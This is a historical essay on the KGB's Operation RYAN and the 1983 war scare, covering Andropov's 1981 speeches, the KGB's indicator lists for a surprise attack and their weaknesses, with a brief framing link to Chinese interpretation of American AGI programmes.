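# Operation RYAN, the Soviet fear of an American first strike, and Chinese readings of American AI programmes

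## Surprise attack and nuclear warning before 1981

In Operation RYAN, the KGB, the Soviet security and espionage service, searched from 1981 onwards for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The name abbreviates the Russian for "nuclear missile attack" (*raketno-yadernoye napadenie*). *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) notes that some documents put a V in front, for *vnezapnoe*, "surprise". The United States was planning no such attack, but the search was still running in the autumn of 1983, when NATO rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. The Soviet defence minister complained publicly that such exercises were becoming hard to tell from the real thing.

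Historians call the episode the war scare, and they disagree about how scared the leaders in Moscow were. The National Security Archive (2018), a Washington research group that publishes declassified papers, finds fear of a Western first strike among senior people in Soviet intelligence, the armed forces and the party leadership. Miles thinks the leaders never took Able Archer for a disguised attack. The case is also relevant now because Chinese officials have to interpret American programmes for artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all mental work) and could make the same kind of mistake.

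### First strikes, warning and worst cases

A first strike is a nuclear attack on an opponent that has not yet used nuclear weapons, meant to destroy most of that opponent's ability to retaliate. A pre-emptive strike is an attack that a government launches because it believes, rightly or wrongly, that the other side is about to attack. A decapitation strike targets leaders and command posts so that no one can order the surviving missiles to fire. Warning time is the time between the first detection of an attack and the arrival of the warheads.

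A simple calculation shows why strategists worry about accurate missiles even when nobody intends to use them. Let *p* be a leader's estimate of the probability that an enemy strike is imminent. Let *W* be his country's losses if he waits and the strike comes, and *F* its losses if he strikes first and the enemy replies with its surviving weapons. His country's expected losses are *pW* if he waits and *F* if he strikes first, so striking first reduces them only when *p* > *F*/*W*. If both arsenals can survive an attack, *F* is nearly as large as *W*, and the leader would have to be almost certain that a strike was coming. A weapon that could destroy missiles or leaders in one blow lowers that threshold on both sides, because its owner loses less by striking first and its potential victim loses more by waiting. Real leaders do not calculate this way, and the formula counts only their own country's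 losses.

Nobody can observe *p* directly, so intelligence services work from indicators, events they take as signs that something hidden, such as an attack, is under way. They distinguish estimates of capability, which cover what weapons an adversary has and what those weapons could do, from estimates of intent, which cover what its leaders mean to do with them. Intent is much harder to estimate. Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA estimator, gives examples in the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. American agencies could follow the build-up of Soviet forces before the interventions in Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Afghanistan in 1979, but could not say whether Soviet leaders would commit those forces. The same was true during the Polish crises of 1980 and 1981, when no intervention came.

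A worst-case assessment fills that gap by treating the most dangerous reading of ambiguous evidence as the one to act on. A decent argument for this is that missing a real attack is far worse than raising a false alarm. But that assumes false alarms do little harm, which is untrue if the response is to ready nuclear forces that the other side is also watching. Senator Gary Hart, in his separate views to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), accepted that worst-case analysis had real value. He objected to making it the main basis of an official estimate, which should give the director's best judgement of what was likely to happen.

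### The Soviet services and what they remembered

The KGB spied abroad through its First Chief Directorate. From its Moscow headquarters, which officers called the Centre, the directorate ran the residencies, KGB stations usually housed in Soviet embassies. The GRU, the separate intelligence service of the armed forces, belonged to the General Staff, the senior officers who drew up war plans and directed military operations. The Politburo, the small committee of Communist Party leaders that took the country's main decisions, stood above them all. The Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, combined a secret police with a foreign espionage arm. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describes RYAN as a joint KGB and Stasi effort to detect a Western first strike, prompted by fear of a decapitation strike against the leadership.

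The men who ran these bodies had lived through 22 June 1941, when Germany invaded the Soviet Union and caught its army unready. German aircraft destroyed more than a thousand Soviet planes on the first day, most of them on the ground. Soviet intelligence had sent warnings for months, but Stalin had dismissed them as provocation or British mischief. A CIA monograph on the war scare (1997) lists memories of this attack among the influences on Soviet threat perceptions and on RYAN. An officer had less to fear from reporting a threat that never came than from playing down a real one and repeating the great error of his parents' generation.

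The second precedent was the Soviet Union's own invasion of Czechoslovakia. In the summer of 1968 the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, held military exercises in the country and then around its borders while Moscow pressed the reformist government in Prague to change course. The troops invaded on the night of 20 August. Exercises are excellent cover for an attack because they give an innocent reason for moving units, testing communications and calling up reserves, and observers relax after several harmless ones. The KGB told its residencies in February 1983 that a Western nuclear attack would probably come "under the guise of maneuvers", in the translation that the National Security Archive published. Soviet officers probably expected this from NATO partly because their own army had done it, but Egypt had also used an exercise to hide its preparations before it attacked across the Suez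 Canal in October 1973.

### American fears and American weapons

American intelligence agencies also misjudged the size of the Soviet missile force. Their main product was the National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgement written for the president. These estimates grossly exaggerated the number of Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) until 1961 and then underestimated it. Garthoff reports that in 1964 the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have between 400 and 700 ICBM launchers by mid-1970, but it had 1,371. By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union was also fitting its missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target, and American critics began to warn of a "window of vulnerability" in which a Soviet strike could destroy nearly all of America's land-based missiles.

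The extent of that danger depended on missile accuracy. Accuracy is usually measured by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius within which half the warheads land. A warhead's power to destroy a hardened silo is inversely proportional to the square of its CEP. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) compares American intelligence estimates with Soviet records. American agencies estimated a CEP of 220 to 280 metres for the improved Soviet missiles of the late 1970s, while Soviet planners, using their own flight tests, put it at 350 to 400 metres. At the midpoint of each range, the American estimate overstates the threat to a silo by a factor of a little over two (375²/250²). By Podvig's estimate, the Soviet force in 1991 had barely reached the silo-killing capability that American intelligence had reported a decade earlier.

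The most sombre American reading came from Team B, a panel of outside experts whom George Bush, then director of central intelligence, allowed to examine the agencies' secret data in 1976. A presidential advisory board had found the official estimates too complacent. The panel's own report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), states that its members were deliberately chosen for their "more somber view" of the Soviet threat. Under Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia, Team B accused the estimators of mirror-imaging, or assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. It held that those leaders believed they could fight and win such a war and were ready to strike first if it looked imminent. Team B knew that the Soviets had spent heavily on research into detecting submarines by means other than sound, but knew of no deployed system. It found the absence "difficult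 to understand" and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one, reasoning by which no evidence could count against the threat. The panel also expected perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, and Garthoff gives the real figure as 235. He judges virtually all its criticisms wrong in hindsight, though he was defending his former profession. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence thought outside review legitimate and some of the technical points valid, but found that the choice of members had "predetermined" the outcome on Soviet objectives. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) still commends the panel for exposing mirror-imaging. The warning against mirror-imaging was sound enough as a general rule, and it applied to the KGB too. Team B may have been less wrong about pre-emption than about bombers, since the National Security Archive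 describes RYAN as an effort to detect a Western strike "with the aim of preempting" it, though Miles disputes that reading.

Scholars also disagree about how much Team B changed official estimates. Podvig thinks it influenced them, while Garthoff attributes most of the later revisions to new evidence. The wider alarm opened the way for the MX, a large land-based missile, and Trident II, a submarine-launched one, both accurate enough to threaten hardened silos. Neither was in service by 1981, so Soviet planners had to judge where the programme was heading. Americans were debating how few of their silos would survive a Soviet attack, and Soviet officers already had some reason to worry about their own. According to Podvig, about 40 per cent of the Soviet Union's 1,400 missile silos were still "soft" in 1979, and American intelligence estimated in 1978 that only about 650 of them would survive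 an American first strike. In 1980, by Garthoff's count, the United States had 9,200 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union 6,000.

From 1974 American officials also spoke openly of limited nuclear options, meaning strikes on selected military targets short of all-out war. In July 1980 President Jimmy Carter signed Presidential Directive 59 (PD-59), which asked for plans to fight a prolonged nuclear conflict and gave more weight to targets such as Soviet command posts. Its defenders argued, reasonably, that a threat to destroy the whole Soviet Union in answer to a small attack was hard to believe and so would not deter one. But to Soviet leaders, plans for fighting a nuclear war in stages could suggest that the Americans thought such a war could be won, a conclusion that Yuri Andropov, the KGB chairman who later led the Soviet Union, would share with his Warsaw Pact allies.

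### Pershing II and the missing minutes

The smaller Pershing II ballistic missile troubled Soviet planners most. On 12 December 1979 NATO ministers decided to station 108 Pershing II launchers and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles in Western Europe. The missiles were all American and carried single warheads. The ministers also offered arms control talks. The British government told Parliament the next day that the decision was a response to Soviet deployments of the Backfire bomber and the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads and the range to cover Western Europe (Hansard, 1979). The new NATO missiles were not due until late 1983, which left four years for negotiation.

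Pershing II replaced Pershing IA, which could reach only the Soviet Union's allies. The new missile could reach Soviet territory. CSIS's *Pershing 2* describes how it steered itself at the end of its flight by comparing radar returns with a stored map of the target area. Its range was disputed. The official figure was 1,800 km, which left Moscow just out of reach, since the city lies roughly 2,000 km from the bases in south-western Germany. Soviet officials used a figure of 2,500 km, which put Moscow well within reach.

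The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Close Calls* (2018) treats the Soviet figure for the Pershing II's range as a mistake, but the Soviets had some basis for it. In the CIA memorandum *Answer on Pershing II* (30 December 1982), the head of the agency's arms control intelligence staff told his director that the missile's contractor had originally claimed a potential range of 2,500 km, and that the Soviets knew it. Soviet planners making a worst-case assessment had good reason to use the contractor's figure instead of the lower official American one, even though 1,800 km seems to have been right for the missile that NATO deployed.

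The same official wrote that Soviet spokesmen stressed distance and flight time both for their own sake and as cover for a third complaint, that the missile was accurate enough to destroy buried command posts. With 108 launchers and one warhead apiece, Pershing II could not disarm a force of about 1,400 ICBMs, but it could threaten the people and communications needed to order their launch, and so open the way for missiles from America. The memorandum suggests that Soviet officials might see this same threat when they considered Pershing II together with MX and PD-59. Miles quotes Yurii Votintsev, who commanded Soviet missile defence, calling the new weapons a "cocked pistol to Moscow's temple".

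Estimates of the Pershing II's flight time varied and tended to be short. Andropov told the West German politician Hans-Jochen Vogel in January 1983 that the missile would arrive in close to six minutes, against thirty for one launched from the United States. The KGB's instructions to residencies that year gave four to six minutes. According to the CIA memorandum, radars on the Polish–Soviet border would first detect the missile eight to ten minutes before impact. A rough calculation supports the longer figure. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile fired to its maximum range *R* stays up for √(2*R*/*g*), where *g* is the acceleration of gravity. That is about ten minutes for 1,800 km and twelve for 2,500 km. A flatter path would be quicker but would reduce the range, so a six-minute flight to Moscow looks doubtful. Cruise missiles could fly 2,500 km, according to Mentzer,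 but at about the speed of an airliner they would need more than two hours to reach Moscow.

Whether the true figure was six minutes or ten made fairly little difference. The CIA official called even eight to ten minutes "essentially" useless as warning. In that time, officers must confirm that the radar or satellite signal is real, reach the leader, explain the situation, obtain an order and pass it to missile crews, who need time to launch. Half an hour leaves time for all this and for some doubt. It allows what strategists call launch under attack, in which a country fires its missiles after detecting the enemy's launch but before the warheads land. The Soviet Union built satellites and radars for this purpose, which the Pentagon later described in *Soviet Military Power*. With ten minutes, the leader may have to decide before anyone can confirm the alarm, and a decapitation strike may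 kill him while his staff are still checking.

Soviet leaders could make up for the lost time in several ways. They could protect their command posts and missiles better, delegate or partly automate the order to fire, negotiate the removal of the American missiles, or keep forces at higher readiness. They could also try to learn of an attack before any missile was launched, by watching for the preparations a government would have to make first. Radars and satellites could do little to detect these preparations. Spies might detect them if a decision for war left traces beyond the president and his advisers.

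## 1981–1982: Andropov orders the search

Yuri Andropov gave the order in two secret speeches to KGB officers in the spring of 1981. Copies of both were kept in the archive of the Ukrainian KGB, which researchers can use, but Moscow has never given them similar access to the KGB's central archive. Until these texts came out, the main source for the start of RYAN was Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who had secretly worked for British intelligence.

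### The speeches of March and May

On 25 March 1981, three weeks after a Communist Party congress, Andropov told the KGB's party organisation what the congress required of it (*The Results of 26th Congress of the CPSU*, 1981). Most of the speech covered subjects other than foreign intelligence, such as oil wells, meat production and the crisis in Poland. He said the objective of foreign intelligence was "not to miss the military preparations of the enemy", above all preparations for a nuclear strike, and not to miss a real risk of war. Officers had to learn the details of such preparations "at the earliest possible stages" and piece them together. He wanted them to watch the United States, its NATO allies and China, which he accused of leaning towards the West. He also told them not to miss a Western breakthrough in military technology, and he complained that crises had sometimes taken the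 service by surprise.

Andropov had little evidence that anyone was preparing an attack. He cited the party's own claim, in its congress report, that the imperialists were speeding up their preparations for war, and he treated Western spying on the Soviet Union as part of those preparations. He reasoned that a nuclear power tries to disable as many vital installations as it can in one strike. The side that knows more about the other's plans therefore gains an advantage long before any missile lands, so intelligence services compete before the war begins. This is true, but a government that only wanted to deter an attack would collect much the same information. The KGB was collecting it about the United States, and Andropov did not think this made the Soviet Union an aggressor.

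The May meeting was the first national conference of KGB leaders in six years, and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, took part. In *On the Tasks of the KGB in Light of the Decisions* (1981), Andropov made the March formula the "main objective" of the intelligence service. He asked for concrete details instead of a general picture, less material "about everything", and new agents with direct access to military and political secrets. His evidence was again general: American doctrines of "limited" nuclear war, the arms race, and Washington's growing closeness to Beijing. But he also gave reasons for thinking war unlikely. He argued that some people in the American ruling class understood what a nuclear war would do and wanted a measure of agreement with Moscow. Western European governments held Washington back because they could imagine such a war on their own continent, and détente, the relaxation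 of tension in the 1970s, would be hard to undo.

One line from the March speech has been given too much weight. The National Security Archive quotes Andropov as saying that the worsening of the international situation had never been so acute since the Second World War and the early Cold War, but the Archive added the words about the international situation in square brackets. In the speech, the sentence follows a remark that KGB officers always stand at the front of the class struggle. In May he made the comparison more plainly, about the confrontation with the enemy's intelligence services, which is a fairly ordinary claim for a KGB chairman to make to his staff.

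Gordievsky's account of the May meeting, published in 1991 and quoted by Jones (2013) in *The 1983 War Scare*, is more dramatic. In it, Brezhnev denounces Reagan's policies, and Andropov declares that the new American administration is actively preparing for nuclear war. Andropov then astonishes his audience by announcing that the Politburo has decided that the KGB and the GRU will cooperate for the first time, in a worldwide operation codenamed RYAN.

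Gordievsky's account matches Andropov's text on the month, Brezhnev's presence and the substance of the order. But the text does not mention RYAN by name, the GRU or the Politburo's decision, and it makes no statement about American intentions as blunt as the one Gordievsky reports. The differences could be innocent. Andropov may have departed from his script, or his staff may have left a secret operation out of a copy meant for provincial offices, most of whose officers had no part in foreign espionage. Gordievsky may also have added things he learned later from the KGB's instructions. The Archive thinks that the speeches, taken with documents from other Soviet-bloc states, largely corroborate him. That seems fair for the existence and purpose of the operation, but less so for the scene in the hall, where anyone who had attended the March meeting had already heard the order.

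### What Andropov believed

On 11 July 1981, less than seven weeks after the second speech, Andropov received Erich Mielke, the head of the Stasi, in Moscow. A Stasi note of the meeting (1981) records him as saying that the United States was "preparing for war, but it is not willing to start a war". He said the Americans were not building factories and palaces in order to destroy them. He believed they wanted enough military superiority to put the Soviet Union in check and then declare checkmate without fighting. He added that this was his subjective opinion and that he might be wrong.

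The Archive takes the remark as an ominous sign that Andropov thought a Western attack at least possible. Miles takes it as evidence that Andropov believed American leaders understood the risks of war. The plain wording better supports Miles, since the point of the chess comparison is that the Americans could win without an attack. His reading also fits the rest of the conversation, in which Andropov complained that the Soviet Union could solve its other problems in two or three years if it did not have to match American military spending, and told Mielke that the main method of the current struggle was political and ideological subversion. However, the two men first talked alone for 75 minutes, without interpreters, and the note does not record what they said.

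Anatoly Dobrynin was the long-serving Soviet ambassador in Washington, and the Archive quotes memoirs he wrote after the Cold War. He said that none of the general secretaries he served had believed an attack could come unexpectedly at any moment, with the "probable exception" of Andropov. While he still ran the KGB, Andropov believed that the Reagan administration was actively preparing for war. In a very private conversation, he warned Dobrynin that Reagan was unpredictable and that one should expect anything from him.

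These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Andropov told Mielke that the Americans were preparing for war but did not want to start one. Dobrynin's account includes almost exactly the first half of that statement and leaves out the second. The Stasi wrote its note at the time, while Dobrynin wrote years later, when he knew about the war scare. But Andropov may have spoken more freely in private to a Soviet diplomat who knew Washington than in front of two delegations. He also told Mielke that nobody knew how the Reagan administration would act.

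The order is weak evidence of what Andropov expected. Unlike launching a pre-emptive strike, watching for an attack makes sense even when one is very unlikely, because it takes little more than officers' time, though neither speech mentions the harm false alarms could do. So Andropov could have thought an American attack unlikely in 1981 and still have made the search for one his service's main task. This is probably the best reading of the evidence for that year.

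It is unclear whether Andropov's view darkened after he succeeded Brezhnev in November 1982. At Brezhnev's funeral he told Vice President George Bush that the two countries had "carelessly squandered" nearly all the stability between them, and he asked for a businesslike dialogue. According to Miles, Andropov's briefing papers for that meeting treated better relations as entirely possible. Yet in January 1983 he told Warsaw Pact leaders that it was difficult to distinguish blackmail from "a genuine readiness to take the final step", a distinction he had seemed able to make in July 1981. He was also trying to rally his allies against the new American missiles, which may partly explain the change.

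### From an order to an operation

The KGB's annual reports to the Soviet leader show that the order had some effect. Andropov sent the report for 1981 to Brezhnev on 10 May 1982. In Jones's translation, it described how the KGB had strengthened its intelligence work "to prevent a possible sudden outbreak of war by the enemy". The report for 1982 went to Andropov, by then general secretary, on 15 March 1983. In it Viktor Chebrikov, then the KGB's chairman, wrote that "primary attention" had gone to questions connected with the danger of a thermonuclear attack. The passages Jones quotes describe the KGB's efforts but include no finding that an attack was being prepared. Chebrikov was writing to the man who had set the priority, so he had good reason to say the KGB was following it.

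Soviet allies supplied part of the material. *Unredacted*, the National Security Archive's blog, draws on the Stasi's notes of its meetings with the KGB between 1981 and 1984. At the July 1981 meeting, Andropov thanked Mielke for information on West German tank production and for a NATO manual. Although he doubted that the Americans meant to start a war, he asked that the Stasi's sources assess the manual and NATO's preparations for war.

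Historians date the start of RYAN differently because they count different things as a start. *Unredacted* gives May 1981, following Gordievsky. The Archive's later collection credits the March speech with introducing the concept, and Jones, in *Is the Possibility of a Third World War Real?*, describes papers in the Ukrainian archive as documenting Andropov's secret announcement of the operation, although Andropov did not use its name in either speech. The name appears in the Centre's February 1983 directive to its residencies, which described the task as having become especially grave, implying that it was not new. In July 1984 Chebrikov set up a dedicated division of 50 officers to coordinate the work. The basic method was older, since Moscow had ordered its embassies in all "capitalist" countries to collect and report such information during the Berlin crisis of 1961.

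Jones calls RYAN the largest peacetime intelligence-gathering operation in history. Miles calls it "little more than a fledgling research and development project" in November 1983 and for many years after. If Miles is right, RYAN could hardly have been what convinced Soviet leaders that an attack was imminent. The Stasi's notes mention 300 new KGB posts for transmitting and evaluating reports, which presumably leaves out the officers abroad who wrote them. Jones and Miles may both be right, about different parts of the work. Any residency could start reporting as soon as the Centre asked, but a system for judging the reports took years to build. If so, the KGB was for a time gathering alarming signs faster than it could assess them.

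### Why the worst case?

Historians' first explanation for the Soviet fear of a surprise attack is the memory of the German attack of 1941, and some direct evidence supports it. A Czechoslovak intelligence officer who worked closely with the KGB on RYAN reported that his Soviet colleagues were obsessed with the parallel between 1941 and 1983, a feeling he thought was almost visceral. Jones takes this from a classified article by Benjamin Fischer, a CIA historian. But the report describes officers in 1983, and memory of 1941 cannot explain the difference Dobrynin saw between Andropov and Brezhnev, who had also lived through 1941 but, by Dobrynin's account, did not expect a sudden attack.

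Andropov's own formative shock was the 1956 uprising in Budapest, where he was the Soviet ambassador. It brought a communist government close to collapse within days, before Soviet troops crushed the revolt. The speeches show signs of such an experience, mostly in the passages about dissent. He warned that a small group with shared attitudes could grow, that its attitudes would harden into convictions and then actions, and that the KGB had to catch the process at the start. He wanted his counter-intelligence officers to see the enemy at the horizon or even beyond it. His order to detect war preparations at the earliest stage applied the same habit to a foreign threat. Hungary therefore helps to explain his faith in early detection, but it does less to explain a fear of missiles. He was also not suspicious of everything. In both speeches he blamed most of the recent railway and industrial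 accidents on carelessness, not sabotage.

Ronald Reagan's rearmament and American naval and air probing of Soviet borders, which Fischer thinks partly produced RYAN, explain why the search grew better than why it began. Reagan had been president for about two months when Andropov first gave the order. His best-known attacks on the Soviet Union, the "ash-heap of history" and "evil empire" speeches, came in June 1982 and March 1983, and NATO had decided on the Pershing II before he took office. Andropov told Mielke that the American turn against détente had nothing to do with who was president and came from a shift in the balance of world forces.

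Much of the problem lay in Andropov's theory that capitalist states were aggressive by nature and became more so as they lost ground. On this view, the Americans had accepted détente only because Soviet strength forced them to, and they abandoned it because it was helping socialism. Andropov could therefore read both American friendliness and American hostility as evidence of the same intent. Team B had reasoned in much the same way about Soviet submarine detection. Andropov was confident in public, but by Fischer's account a 1981 KGB estimate concluded that the Soviet Union was in effect losing the Cold War. A government in that position had good reason to worry about a technological breakthrough that would give the other side a decisive advantage.

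The KGB also stood to gain from a large mission. Andropov argued in March that the contest between intelligence services came before the war, which would make his service the country's first line of defence and support the case for the 300 posts. Andrian Danilevich, a strategist on the General Staff, a rival of the KGB, later suggested that the KGB may have overstated the tension of 1983 because its officers exaggerated military matters they did not understand. None of these sources shows that Andropov gave the order to gain budget or influence, and he already sat on the Politburo. Institutional interest probably did more to keep the operation going than to start it.

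Hardly anyone had a reason to argue against the search. Andropov asked for accurate and reliable information, but his order "not to miss" warned only against overlooking a threat, and he gave no instruction to report evidence that the Americans were *not* preparing an attack. He based his warning mainly on a party congress report, which a KGB officer could not easily contradict. Even the chairman presented his doubts to Mielke as a personal opinion. Markus Wolf, who ran the Stasi's foreign espionage, wrote in his memoirs that he had found the exercise "a burdensome waste of time" but had carried it out because such orders were no more open to discussion than any others from above.

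## 1983–1986: the indicator lists and how they could mislead

In 1981 Andropov ordered the KGB to detect preparations for war at the earliest stage, but he did not specify what they would look like, and the Centre spent the next few years working that out. Residencies in the United States, Western Europe, Japan and some Third World countries received their first RYAN requirements in November 1981 (Fischer 1997, *A Cold War Conundrum*). In January 1982 the Centre told them to give the task high priority in their annual plans. The fullest early instructions date from 17 February 1983, nine months before the Pershing II missiles were due in West Germany.

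### The directive of February 1983

The Centre addressed the directive to the head of each residency by name and marked it "strictly personal". Arkady Guk received the London copy under his cover name, Yermakov. Gordievsky, who worked in the same residency, took it out of the embassy in his pocket and gave it to his British case officer, according to CrimeReads' *Oleg Gordievsky the Greatest Spy You've Never Heard Of*. He and the historian Christopher Andrew published it in 1991, with only the first page reproduced in Russian and the rest in English translation. Jones regrets this, because outsiders cannot check the rest against the original. Papers from Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia describe similar work, so the text is probably sound.

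The Centre wanted a continual watch for signs that Western leaders were deciding to use nuclear weapons or preparing to launch them. It gave each residency seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones. Officers had to identify shelters and evacuation routes and find out how much blood the blood banks held. They had to watch the people who would make nuclear decisions, the buildings where they would make them, the lines of communication, the nuclear weapons depots, and the heads of churches and banks. The Centre expected a report every fortnight. It told residency heads to use their whole operational staff, assign existing agents to the task and recruit new ones, preferably among the service and technical staff of important installations.

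The Centre was interested in clergymen and bankers presumably because it expected a capitalist government to warn such people of an attack in advance. Its 1984 catalogue includes a related sign, the president consulting "influential members of business circles" about an attack.

An attachment set out the reasoning behind the tasks. Once the Soviet Union had detected a launch from American territory and worked out where the missiles were heading, it would have about 20 minutes to react, and Pershing II missiles would leave even less time. The United States also kept much of its strategic force ready to fire. Officers therefore had to find signs of an attack "before the order is given to the troops" (quoted by the Nuclear Museum). The Centre assumed that even a secret decision would require consultations among allies and instructions to many offices, some of which would be visible. Jones judges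 the Centre's account of how NATO would go to war thorough and accurate, including its summary of the five American alert levels.

The Centre called the time gained in this way essential for "retaliatory measures". Fischer thinks the phrase meant pre-emption, because a government with reliable news of an imminent attack would hardly wait for the missiles to land, and he suggests that the Soviet high command intended to destroy the Pershings first. That is plausible, but early warning would also allow time for other measures, such as moving leaders to bunkers and submarines out to sea, and the wording does not show what the Centre had in mind.

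Jones thinks that watching communications, nuclear decision-makers and above all missile depots might have given real warning of an attack, but that many of the other subjects on the lists would have been very poor guides. Officers had to spend time on the good and the poor indicators alike. Yuri Shvets, who served in the KGB's Washington residency, recalled that RYAN took an inordinate amount of time and that its results went into the Politburo's daily briefing books.

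### The catalogue of 1984

In autumn 1983 Vladimir Kryuchkov, head of KGB foreign intelligence, told the Stasi that a KGB research institute had filled seven binders with possible indicators. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Project RYaN*, he added that Moscow had not yet taken any central decisions on RYAN, which is one reason some historians doubt that the system was operational in 1983. By summer 1984 his directorate had produced a single list, *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984). It survives in a German translation that the HV A, the Stasi's foreign espionage arm under Markus Wolf, circulated that August.

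The compilers divided the indicators into five areas: political, military, intelligence services, civil defence and economic. Within each area they numbered the main tasks, then the Western measures relevant to each task, then the "special indicators" that might reveal each measure. Political indicator 1.1.6, for example, falls under task 1, detecting the political decision to attack, and measure 1.1, extraordinary meetings of the National Security Council. The numbering restarts in each area, so a code is ambiguous without the area's name.

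| Area | Code | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 1.1.6 | Many official cars parked at or near the White House |
| Political | 3.2.8 | Urgent "Whisky" messages, in which NATO commanders ask permission to use nuclear weapons |
| Military | 2.1.3 | More traffic on "Green Pine" and other communication systems |
| Intelligence services | 2.1.8 | Closure of some Soviet offices and expulsion of Soviet staff |
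| Civil defence | 3.2.1 | A mass campaign for blood donors |
| Civil defence | 5.1.1 | Closure of the largest museums, perhaps on the pretext of repairs |
| Economic | 1.2.1 | Transfer of the big banks' assets abroad, especially to Switzerland |
| Economic | 2.2.2 | Mass slaughter of livestock and long-term storage of the meat |

The KGB knew some American and NATO preparations for war well. Its officers could describe how NATO's situation room at Evere in Belgium normally passed intelligence to member governments, and how that routine would change in an emergency. They knew that the telephone company AT&T had an underground shelter at Netcong, New Jersey, and they listed the street addresses of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which was responsible for American civil defence. According to Schaefer and colleagues, NATO headquarters was the one place where both the KGB and the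 HV A had well-placed agents. Jones, one of those colleagues, finds the full catalogue more rational than the shorter list that Gordievsky published. He points out that RYAN's watchers had identified two presidential aircraft equipped to work in a nuclear war. Compiling such lists was also ordinary practice. In 1985 the CIA was drawing up its own list of signs of a Warsaw Pact attack for its station chiefs to monitor.

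Historians usually give the number of RYAN indicators as 292, but they date the figure differently. Schaefer connects it with the KGB catalogue of 1984–85, while Jones writes that the seven binders had grown into a catalogue of 292 by May 1986. The figure appears in the Stasi's *Report on Development and Achieved State of Work Regarding Early Recognition* (1986), where HV A officers claimed to have covered 226 of the 292 indicators, or 77 per cent. Fischer thinks they were counting the HV A's own catalogue, which was modelled on the KGB's. He is probably right, because the KGB text of 1984 contains about 200 special indicators, or about 250 with the broader measures above them, and both totals are well short of 292. Either the East Germans had lengthened the list or the KGB had enlarged its own by 1986.

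### Offices, computers and the end of the operation

The KGB also needed people to read what came in. In August 1984 Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of its foreign intelligence, spent five days in East Berlin explaining the new arrangements. Wolf (1984) recorded the talks in *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem*. A division that Chebrikov had set up that July within the foreign intelligence service's information department was to have four sections and 50 of RYAN's 300 posts. About 15 officers would keep a round-the-clock watch, two to a shift. Other sections would analyse the indicators, judge whether events amounted to a real crisis and coordinate the work. The section names were provisional because the KGB was still working out the system.

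Fischer reports that the KGB struggled to find and train suitable staff, and takes this as a sign that it had little experience of warning intelligence. Two former East German officers he cites elsewhere say that before the 1980s the Warsaw Pact had left this work entirely to military intelligence, which would explain the KGB's inexperience. Andropov had given it a job that the GRU had been doing for years.

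Under the new scheme, the heads of residencies were to report on RYAN directly to the head of foreign intelligence every month, and at once if something was urgent. They received about five pages of explanation and one or two tasks in each of the five areas. The Centre withheld the catalogue itself to keep it secret and to avoid boilerplate answers. This was sensible, because an officer with a list of 200 signs will be tempted to find some of them. But it also meant that an officer in Washington who could judge whether a full car park was normal on a Tuesday did not know that the Centre was counting them.

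Shapkin wanted technology that could transmit and evaluate reports in real time, and the KGB had revised its research and procurement plans accordingly. It already had an older program for scoring the relative strength of the two blocs. After seeing the HV A's machines, Shapkin advised the East Germans that, in Soviet experience, computer projects were likely to fail without a common logic and compatible software. Wolf's note records this as Shapkin's advice, though Jones reads the sentence as a snide remark by Wolf about Soviet computing. Nearly two years later, the Stasi still listed a "concept" for using computers in early warning among its future tasks.

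Jones also finds evidence of Wolf's scepticism in the note, where Wolf wrote that someone must constantly assess whether developments "actually constitute a crisis or not". In context, though, the sentence describes the duties of one of the new KGB sections, and elsewhere in the note Wolf recorded the HV A's full agreement with the Soviet proposals. The evidence that he privately thought the work a waste of time comes mainly from his memoirs, published in 1997, when he had good reason to distance himself from the work. The slow pace of the East German effort gives his account a little support. Mielke signed his order on early warning only in February 1985, and the HV A took another year to set up its situation centre. Fischer thinks the HV A may have been stalling, though large bureaucracies are often slow without any deliberate delay.

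Fischer shows from the East German papers that RYAN was growing in mid-1984, when Gordievsky believed it had begun to wind down. Gordievsky had lost access to KGB cables by then. RYAN outlasted the tension that had produced it, and the published monthly reports run from August 1986 to April 1989. One of them, the KGB's *About results of intelligence activities to note indicators* (1987), covers that year's Able Archer exercise, and Jones notes that it describes the nuclear consultations as taking place within the exercise. Two months earlier, the KGB had reported the planned elimination of intermediate-range missiles under the heading of indicators for a sudden nuclear attack. The last report in the series, the KGB's *About detection of indicators for a sudden nuclear missile attack* (1989), opens with a meeting of NATO's Nuclear Planning Group.

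According to the Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf*, regular reports continued through 1991, the year the Soviet Union dissolved. Vadim Bakatin, the last chairman of the KGB, dismissed RYAN as a relic of the Cold War and "a sort of window dressing". He said it had been reduced to regular reports that a given country did not intend to drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union in the next few days.

### What else could cause the signs

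The value of a sign depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the sign appears when an attack is coming than when it is not. A sign that appears equally often in both cases has a ratio of one and is worthless, however sinister it looks. The KGB's compilers put most of their effort into imagining what would happen before an attack, and seem to have done much less to find out how often the same things happened anyway. The Stasi understood the problem by 1986, when its officers wrote that they could assess unusual events only against a continuously monitored picture of normal life. They gave this as a reason for setting up their situation centre, which opened three years after the Centre sent out its directive.

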